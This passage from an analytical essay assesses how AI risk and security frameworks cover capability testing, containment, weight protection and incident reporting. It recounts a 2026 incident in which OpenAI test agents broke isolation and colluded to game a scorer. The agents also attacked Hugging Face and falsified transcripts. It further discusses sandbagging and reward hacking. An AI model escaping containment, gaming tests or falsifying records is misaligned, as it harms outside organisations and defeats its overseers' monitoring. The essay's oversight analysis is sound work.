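The passage on stopping development has the same difficulty. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities to be low with its safeguards, "but still not negligible". Read literally, the passage means that development should stop because a catastrophic risk is present. Anthropic could answer that it has managed the risk sufficiently, and nothing in the text settles which reading is right.

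### What makes a capability test adequate

A test that allows too few attempts can miss an ability the model has. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task in 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will see it fail 95% of the time. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Both testers could fully document their methods and meet Measure 2.1, but the first would probably report that the model lacks the ability and the second that it has it.

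Anthropic's tests have the same problem. In one of the automated evaluations of Mythos 5.1, the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A higher token limit might have produced a higher score. Publishing scores at several limits would show whether the result had levelled off, but the framework doesn't call for this.

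Testing a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 may also have influenced the results. This version still refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also acknowledges a more troubling possibility, that some of the weaknesses seen in red teaming are more pronounced in this version, though not unique to it. The model's overconfidence and lack of new ideas are among Anthropic's main reasons for its negative finding on CB-2. If removing the refusals also made the model worse at science, the test would understate what someone could do with the ordinary version after bypassing its safeguards.

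Measure 2.13 comes closest to requiring developers to check whether a model could have done better on a test, since it calls for evaluating whether the tests are effective. But a developer could satisfy it by checking only that its automated grader agrees with human graders.

A harder problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found the model of that name, released in February 2026, could often tell tests from real use even when it did not mention the difference. A model that knows it is being tested might behave more cautiously than usual, or deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

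Anthropic used a language model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals and sandbagging. According to the blogger thezvi, the company thought a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever revealing it in its written reasoning. Thezvi doubts that this will hold for more capable models. The doubt seems justified, since Anthropic had already found that the model's awareness of tests did not always show in what it wrote. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic also lists as a limit of its analysis of misaligned models that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

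Measure 2.3 of the AI RMF calls for tests under conditions similar to those in which people will use the system. This helps a little because realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. But a test for weapons capabilities has to differ from ordinary use, since the testers remove safeguards that customers will always encounter. If the model recognises the test, the developer could discount the result, repeat the test in disguise or assume that the model has reached the threshold. These choices can lead to opposite release decisions, and none of the framework's outcomes favours one over another.

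### Can profiles fill the gap?

A defender of the framework would answer this criticism by saying that the details are supposed to come from profiles, not the framework itself. NIST wrote the AI RMF in terms of outcomes so that it would suit a hospital as well as an AI developer and would still apply as technology changed.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made a similar case in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023). They compared three ways of organising a developer's defences: by function (as the AI RMF does), by stage of development, and by attackers' methods. They recommended starting with the AI RMF because it was the most ready to use, and filling it in with agreed priorities for frontier developers and a detailed catalogue of controls. The AI RMF is general, but when they used it to examine the voluntary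 commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023, they found important gaps, including the lack of a pre-deployment review tied to the results of risk assessments.

The reply is largely right about how the framework should work. The Generative AI Profile turned a general call to measure risks into a suggested test plan for weapons capabilities, and Berkeley linked such tests to the decision to proceed. Elicitation is now covered only in name. A further profile could cover it in substance by describing how to do it well, for instance by calling for several test budgets, an estimate of the effect of refusals, and a rule for tests that the model recognises as tests.

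But we can only credit a framework with details that someone has written. Ee and colleagues themselves warn that an approach based on functions makes it hard to judge how well an organisation has covered particular threats. NIST's recent work on profiles has also focused elsewhere. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor, describes as guidance for energy, water and transport operators. A water company needs that guidance to decide whether to trust a model, but the guidance won't help the model's developer find out what the model can do.

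Even an excellent profile would still be voluntary guidance, so it could not by itself raise any practice to coverage in test. A developer could adopt the profile, skip the expensive parts and still describe its work as aligned with NIST.

### Coverage of the five practices

The framework covers release decisions better than its place in the crosswalk suggests, because the passage on stopping supplies what Manage 1.1 lacks. Manage 2.4 calls for ways to override or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. This is close to containment, but a company could meet it by adding an off switch to a product already on sale, without isolating a model under test.

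Measure 2.7 calls for an evaluation of a system's security and resilience, and the Generative AI Profile notes that attackers may target model weights, but neither text sets a level of protection for the weights. Manage 4.3 calls for telling affected people about incidents. Govern 4.3 calls for practices that support information sharing, which could include warnings to other developers.

| Practice | Nearest parts of the framework and its profiles | Coverage |
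|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Map 5.1; Measure 1.1, 2.1 and 2.13; weapons risk area of the Generative AI Profile | In substance for planning tests and recording results; in name for elicitation and for tests that the model recognises |
| Release decisions | Manage 1.1; passage on stopping; Govern 1.3 actions in the Generative AI Profile | In substance, with limits that the developer sets |
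| Containment | Manage 2.4; Measure 2.6 | In name |
| Protection of model weights | Measure 2.7; information security risk area of the Generative AI Profile | In name |
| Incident reporting | Manage 4.3; Govern 4.3 | In substance for informing affected people; in name for near misses and warnings to other developers |

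## ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most security measures to ISO/IEC 27001, so the security frameworks should offer the best coverage of containment and the protection of model weights. This expectation can be checked against a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI advertised both an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and SOC 2 audits.

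### What the auditors examine

ISO/IEC 27001 works like ISO/IEC 42001, but for risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Its Annex A has 93 reference controls, and the company again records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. The certification body samples evidence to check whether the company follows its own arrangements.

The company also sets the scope. It must document the scope and consider how the activities inside it depend on those outside, but the scope can be a single product. A bank could certify its payment service and leave out the lab where its staff try new software.

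A SOC 2 report covers only the system that management describes. Most of these reports are confidential, but METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* is public. It describes one system, METR's platform for running model evaluations, and the accountant's opinion is limited to that system. SOC 2's security criteria come in nine groups, including the control environment, risk assessment, system operations and change management. METR's Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date, whereas OpenAI's Type 2 reports also cover whether the controls worked over a period of time.

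In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company meets its service commitments, which are mostly promises to customers, and the requirements that follow from them. That test doesn't easily cover harm to people who have no contract with the company.

### OpenAI's stated position

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes a security programme "aligned with" ISO/IEC 27001 and supported by SOC 2 Type 2 audits. The programme is meant to protect model weights and training data as well as customer data. The measures it lists against insider threats include running models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with outbound connections restricted by default.

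OpenAI's public statements describe audit scope by product. In its compliance table of 28 July, OpenAI lists eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, and marks six as in scope for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. On its trust portal, OpenAI says its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI does not mention research or test environments on either page.

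The latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026. That period included several warning signs, but it ended eight days before the agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on the isolated environment to contain them. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release took part in the attack, and the research model did most of the damage.

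Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat, first inside OpenAI's systems and then outside them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

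OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they got into four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they then turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July and could read 956 stored secrets.

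METR's account is the best outside check on these events, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's repairs.

### Discovery and disclosure

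Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an attack by an autonomous AI system, with more than 17,000 recorded events, and says the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July the company connected them to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it made its role public. It acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but by then nine days had passed since its agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems.

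OpenAI could have understood the problem earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

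### The training pauses

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. In August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. According to Fortune, other research and product work continued.

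A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

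During the pause, OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its strengthened defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed these problems, and reported finding no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

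### Matching the failures to existing controls

Both frameworks have entries for everything that failed in the incident or that OpenAI later changed. The numbers in the table come from ISO/IEC 27001's Annex A and the SOC 2 criteria.

| What failed or changed | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test environments | Segregation of networks (8.22); separation of development, test and production (8.31) | Logical access (CC6.1) | Separate virtual machines for risky code, behind two layers of network isolation |
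| Outbound connections | Networks security (8.20); data leakage prevention (8.12) | Movement of information (CC6.7) | A short list of approved destinations; no direct internet access for high-risk work |
| Monitoring | Logging (8.15); monitoring activities (8.16) | Detection of anomalies (CC7.2) | Monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at Sol's level or above use tools in training or tests |
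| Authority to stop a run | Decisions on security events (5.25); incident response (5.26) | Evaluating and responding to incidents (CC7.3, CC7.4) | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Notice to third parties | Contact with authorities (5.5); incident response (5.26) | Communication with outsiders (CC2.3) | Notices to affected organisations; planned rules on who decides about them |

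An auditor could therefore classify the whole incident under existing headings, but that does not explain why certification failed to prevent it. The systems may have been outside the audit, the controls may have been too weak, or there may have been no control that addressed the problem.

### Was the test environment in scope?

The public evidence does not settle how broad the certificate's scope is. OpenAI's May framework suggests a broad scope, because it presents one programme that protects model weights and runs models in sandboxes, and names SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 as assurance for its controls. The portal's description of the certificate names only three services, which suggests a narrow scope. But a list of products does not reliably show which underlying systems are covered. A network or login service that research and customer products share could be in scope without being listed.

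The scope statement on the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and the system description in the SOC 2 report should show whether test environments are covered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to collect a developer's SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports and check that training environments are covered. After this incident, auditors should also check that test environments are covered.

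Whether the environment was in scope affects how to judge the audits. If it was out of scope, the incident is weak evidence about the auditors' work but good evidence about how much customers can infer from a certificate. If it was in scope, the accountant had reason to examine the administrator-level compromise of 26 June and the alert of 27 June, because both fell in the last week of the SOC 2 period.

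Research systems can also use customer data in ways that a product list doesn't show. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes research agents posting 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites. OpenAI had included the images in its training data. It generally does not train on business customers' data, so the images probably came from individual accounts, which the table of enterprise products does not cover.

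### Controls that existed but did not work

OpenAI's account shows that, for several of the failures, a control was in place but fell short. The clearest case is the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool worked and staff investigated, but they reached the wrong decision. If an accountant had checked a random sample of 25 out of, say, 1,000 alerts to see whether staff investigated them and recorded the outcome, the chance of including this one would have been 2.5%. Even if the sample had included it, the accountant might have found a complete record and passed it.

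The outbound restrictions failed in a different way. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, which was supposed to block unauthorised connections. However, agents still needed some outside software, and OpenAI had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) traces the escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure that had more access than it needed. This breaches least privilege, the rule that every account and system should have only the access its task requires. Many workloads also shared the same credential for that service, which reviewers should question in an ordinary access review.

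Both frameworks make this kind of failure hard to penalise, because an auditor who accepts a risk assessment that underestimates the attacker will probably accept the weak controls based on it.

OpenAI also had a better monitoring tool that it did not use on the agents in these evaluations, although it already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and most internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but benefits from hindsight, because the company has tuned its monitors since the incident. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so auditors who rely on such records should check that agents cannot alter them.

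Authority to act was another weak point. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) credits Hugging Face's recovery partly to having people with the authority to isolate and rebuild systems. OpenAI's on-call staff also had some authority over the run in June, but no rule made stopping the default. The new 30-minute limit does so for the most severe alerts. An auditor could test it by comparing the time of each such alert with the time of the pause.

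OpenAI was late in notifying third parties. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of that activity dated from earlier in the summer. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both support a requirement to notify outsiders, but neither sets a deadline for a company to tell an unrelated organisation that its software has broken into that organisation's systems.

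Other developers' incidents look more ordinary. Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular, an outside testing firm, where a model attacked a real website because its address matched a fictional target's. Existing controls on configuration and suppliers cover such mistakes.

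### When the model is the actor

Security standards were written to address threats from outsiders, employees and malicious software. Outsiders have to break in, but OpenAI had already put these agents inside its network and given them tools. Companies manage the risk from employees with background checks, contracts and the threat of dismissal, which do not work on a model. OpenAI's own framework lists model sandboxing under insider threats, which is probably the closest existing category.

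Access controls illustrate the problem. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this. Access controls determine who may use a service, and these agents were permitted users, so an auditor who checked the list of permissions would have found nothing wrong.

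Training may also have made the problem worse. In some runs, models received rewards after using unintended methods, which made them more likely to use such methods again. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 requires developers to review which behaviors they reward during training.

The test conditions also mattered. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. That is a larger effect than most security controls have, yet an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would have no reason to look for the measure that produced it.

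A security engineer could reply that a model is software, and that a company should isolate untrusted software regardless of why it misbehaves. This is largely right about containment, since the agents' intentions would have mattered much less with better isolation. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as important as ever, and most of its fixes are stricter versions of familiar controls.

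But isolation alone isn't enough. The agents OpenAI tested in September still found ways out of an environment that it had just strengthened. The damage also depends on how a model behaves when a barrier fails. In July, some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and declined to take part, while others went ahead. Developers need to test this behaviour separately, and the security frameworks don't provide for such tests.

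Both frameworks also fit this incident poorly because they mainly protect a company's own information and its customers' information from attack, and the victim here was another company. OpenAI reported no effect on its customer data or on how its products worked. So although this was one of the most serious AI incidents so far, an accountant doing a SOC 2 examination could still find that OpenAI had kept its promises to customers.

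### Model weights and theft by states

The frameworks cover model weights better, because weights are information that the company wants to keep secret. OpenAI's May framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person for access to unreleased weights. All of these fit ISO/IEC 27001's controls on access and cryptography, and an auditor can test them. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

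Ordinary certification does not establish that these measures would stop a state attacker. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to gather information on threats, but it does not specify which class of attacker the controls must withstand, and the company can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's framework does not specify one either. An auditor might sample ten requests for access to the model weights and confirm that two people approved each one. This is good evidence that staff follow the rule, but it is little evidence that the controls would stop an intelligence service that recruits an approver or exploits a previously unknown software flaw.

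The incident is some evidence on this question, because OpenAI's agents repeatedly found and combined unknown flaws and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A capable state agency can presumably do the same. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents started inside the research network, and a foreign agency would first have to get in unless it recruited an employee. A developer that wants to show protection against states would have to include state attackers in its risk criteria and have specialists attempt the theft, and neither framework requires either step.

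### Coverage of the five practices

These ratings assume that the relevant systems are within the scope of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or the SOC 2 report. If they are not, neither framework's audit tests them.

| Practice | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | In name: security testing looks for flaws in systems, not for what a model can do | In name |
| Release decisions | In test for approving changes; in name for limits on severe harm | In test for approving and testing changes; in name for limits on severe harm |
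| Containment | In test for the isolation, outbound limits and monitoring that the developer has adopted; in name for how a model uses access it is allowed | In test for the controls that management describes; in name for how a model uses access it is allowed |
| Protection of model weights | In test, at a strength the developer chooses; in name for theft by states | In test where the described system includes the weights; in name for theft by states |
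| Incident reporting | In test for following the developer's own response plan; in name for near misses and for prompt notice to outside victims | In test for promised notices to customers; in name for near misses and for victims who are not customers |

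## OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the laws that ask for standards

OpenAI obtained its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and SOC 2 audits voluntarily. Since January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to explain publicly how they use standards, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same topics. OpenAI responds to both in one document, its Frontier Governance Framework. It is a good test of how much a developer has to disclose about what it takes from a standard.

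### California's duty on standards

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before convening a working group to propose a policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). By September 2025, legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The first is building "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The other nine include capability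 thresholds, decisions to release a model, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and risks from internal use.

The act names no standard and doesn't require a developer to conform to one. Some summaries make the duty sound stricter. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says frameworks must show alignment with standards, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists alignment among the required contents. Under the statute's wording, a developer could arguably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to follow it.

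The act gives outside documents legal force for incident reporting, but it has no such mechanism for its duty on standards. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The designation is in effect an official mapping between the federal and state requirements. A developer that chooses to comply through the designated document violates the act if it fails to meet that document's requirements.

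Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a compliant framework, failing to follow it, and making a materially false or misleading statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

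The duty to comply probably matters more than the fine, because a court can now hold a developer to its own published promises. That comes close to coverage in test. But a developer can hardly violate a statement that standards influenced its thinking, as it could a promise to withhold a model at a stated threshold.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the European market. Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties, and its Safety and Security chapter deals with severe harm. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

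METR (2025) published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter. The developer identifies risks, analyses them and then decides whether to accept them. OpenAI's framework and ISO 31000 follow the same order, and ISO 31000 calls the last step risk evaluation. Ideas from the ISO standards therefore reach developers through the Code, usually without a citation. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that the Code and NIST's Generative AI Profile build indirectly on both risk management standards and developers' policies, but often don't state how the two relate.

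Harmonised standards, which carry a legal presumption of conformity, would make the link explicit, but Dhiman's 2026 comparison still treats them as forthcoming. The European Commission's first request to the European standards bodies covered high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, not general-purpose models. Until a suitable standard exists, developers can rely on the Code.

### What OpenAI published

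OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is undated but was online by 28 May 2026. OpenAI presents it as its California framework and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond the law.

The framework sets three **risk tiers** for each of cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control. The top cyber tier repeats the definition of "Critical" that OpenAI later applied to GPT-6 Astra. A model in the second loss-of-control tier can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk but has not set tiers for it, because it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. The tier tables do not include the safeguards each tier requires.

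The next element is the **acceptance of residual risk**, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it enough. It treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do and adds safety margins. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that judgement. An auditor would find this record very useful. But OpenAI doesn't define "acceptable levels", so an outsider cannot work out which results would stop a release.

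OpenAI has an internal incident response plan. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. They judge its severity, look for the root cause and check whether a law requires a report. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI refers only to "required deadlines".

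The **security** chapter is the most specific about standards, since it links the company's programme to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 audits.

OpenAI also promises to assess each year whether the framework is still adequate, taking account of new laws, model capabilities and industry standards. Its legal department oversees updates. Material changes go to a board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the EU Code. OpenAI will publish those changes, with reasons, within 30 days, the same limit that SB 53 sets.

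The framework's scope is narrower than these promises suggest. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", and for internal deployment it addresses the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage in the July attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would count that model as covered.

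OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards", and gives ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF as examples. It says it also draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies and on industry best practices. These statements mention all three kinds of source listed in SB 53. OpenAI cites no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 or subcategory of the AI RMF, and does not explain what it adopted from either or left out.

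### What a mapping would reveal

The following table pairs four parts of OpenAI's framework with the nearest entries in the two AI standards that OpenAI names. The framework itself has no similar table.

| Part of OpenAI's framework | Nearest entries | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | ISO/IEC 42001 clause 6.1.2; AI RMF Map 1.5 | The entries call for limits on acceptable risk; the tiers describe what a model can do |
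| Acceptance of residual risk | ISO/IEC 42001 clause 6.1.3; AI RMF Measure 2.6 | ISO requires designated managers to accept the remaining risk; OpenAI does not name them here |
| Incident response | ISO/IEC 42001 control A.8.4; AI RMF Manage 4.3 | The entries concern telling users or affected people; OpenAI commits to required reports to authorities and considers other outreach case by case |
| Yearly assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 clause 9; AI RMF Govern 1.5 | ISO requires internal audits of whether staff follow the rules; OpenAI mainly reviews whether its rules are adequate |

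In NIST's terms, each pair only "intersects". These differences don't prove that OpenAI falls short of the standards, because its internal procedures may well include what the public text lacks. For the second row, OpenAI refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides. For the fourth, it promises a repair plan if it finds it has not followed the EU Code, but makes no such promise for California.

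Still, even four rows raise questions that the phrase "informed by" obscures. The row on incidents mattered in practice in 2026, when OpenAI had to notify more than 100 outside organisations of its agents' unauthorised activity. Many of those organisations may have been neither customers nor authorities.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic describes a structure close to OpenAI's, with capability tiers for cyber offence, the same four kinds of weapon, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework also covers protecting model weights and responding to incidents. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any ISO or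 NIST document, although the company already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic separates the legal document from its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which still states what Anthropic believes best practice should be. In the announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it openly dropped the RSP's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. SB 53 would restrict such a change only if the pledge was also in the framework that Anthropic published under the act. Even then, the company could remove the pledge if it published a justification within 30 days.

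Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses more risk-management terms. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on a personal website, describes the process. Google DeepMind first runs early-warning tests, then assesses the inherent risk (the risk before safeguards), applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. An ISO auditor would recognise each step, and the shared terms would make a mapping easier to write.

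### Is a general reference enough?

Leaving the duty loose is defensible. In its announcement, Anthropic calls for flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as a consensus on best practice emerges, and warns against locking in technical methods that may not make sense later. Existing standards also provide little guidance on some practices. ISO/IEC 42001 covers capability evaluations only nominally, so a detailed mapping of OpenAI's biological tests to it would mostly record vague links.

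The fate of recent state bills also supports this view. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. A bill that required a clause-by-clause mapping might therefore not have passed.

Critics reply that nobody can check a general reference. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, including staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. But an employee who wanted to report that OpenAI had ignored ISO/IEC 42001 would struggle to identify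 a specific commitment the company had broken.

The penalties may even discourage developers from publishing detailed frameworks. Suppose one developer writes that standards inform its approach, while another writes that a named manager approves every residual risk, as clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. If both skip an approval, only the second has failed to comply with its framework and risks a fine, so a cautious lawyer would prefer the first developer's wording.

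On balance, the critics have the better argument, mainly because a more useful disclosure would take little extra work. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already lists and justifies its choice of controls in a Statement of Applicability. Anthropic must have one for whatever its certificate covers. A developer could publish a similar list for its safety framework and redact trade secrets or sensitive security details, as SB 53 allows. The developer could still change the framework and update the list at the same time.

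However, a list of matching clauses alone would add little, for the same reasons that apply to the NIST-hosted crosswalk. Developers would need to explain where and why they depart from a standard. For example, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and it could explain why it also uses capability tiers.

Both companies have since called for stronger rules, though not on this point. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53 so that developers would monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information. In a June proposal, Anthropic opposed federal limits on state AI laws unless Congress adopted rules at least as strong as the proposal's own measures on catastrophic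 risk, which go well beyond lightweight disclosure.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

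On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the reports and new safeguards it has produced since July.

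Neither news report mentions SB 53, but the complaint may still rely on it. Either way, the suit is relevant to the duty on standards because Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed and exploitable environment.

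OpenAI says in its framework that models run in a sandbox with outbound connections restricted by default, and that claim bears directly on this allegation. Bonta could cite the July attack as evidence that the claim was misleading, and OpenAI could answer that the restrictions existed and that it reasonably believed they worked. The sentence about ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF contains nothing definite enough for the two sides to argue about in this way.

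Yet the sandbox sentence is general enough to describe both the defences that failed in July and the stronger ones OpenAI built afterwards. A developer can therefore overhaul its controls without changing such a sentence, which keeps the framework adaptable but leaves readers unaware of the overhaul.

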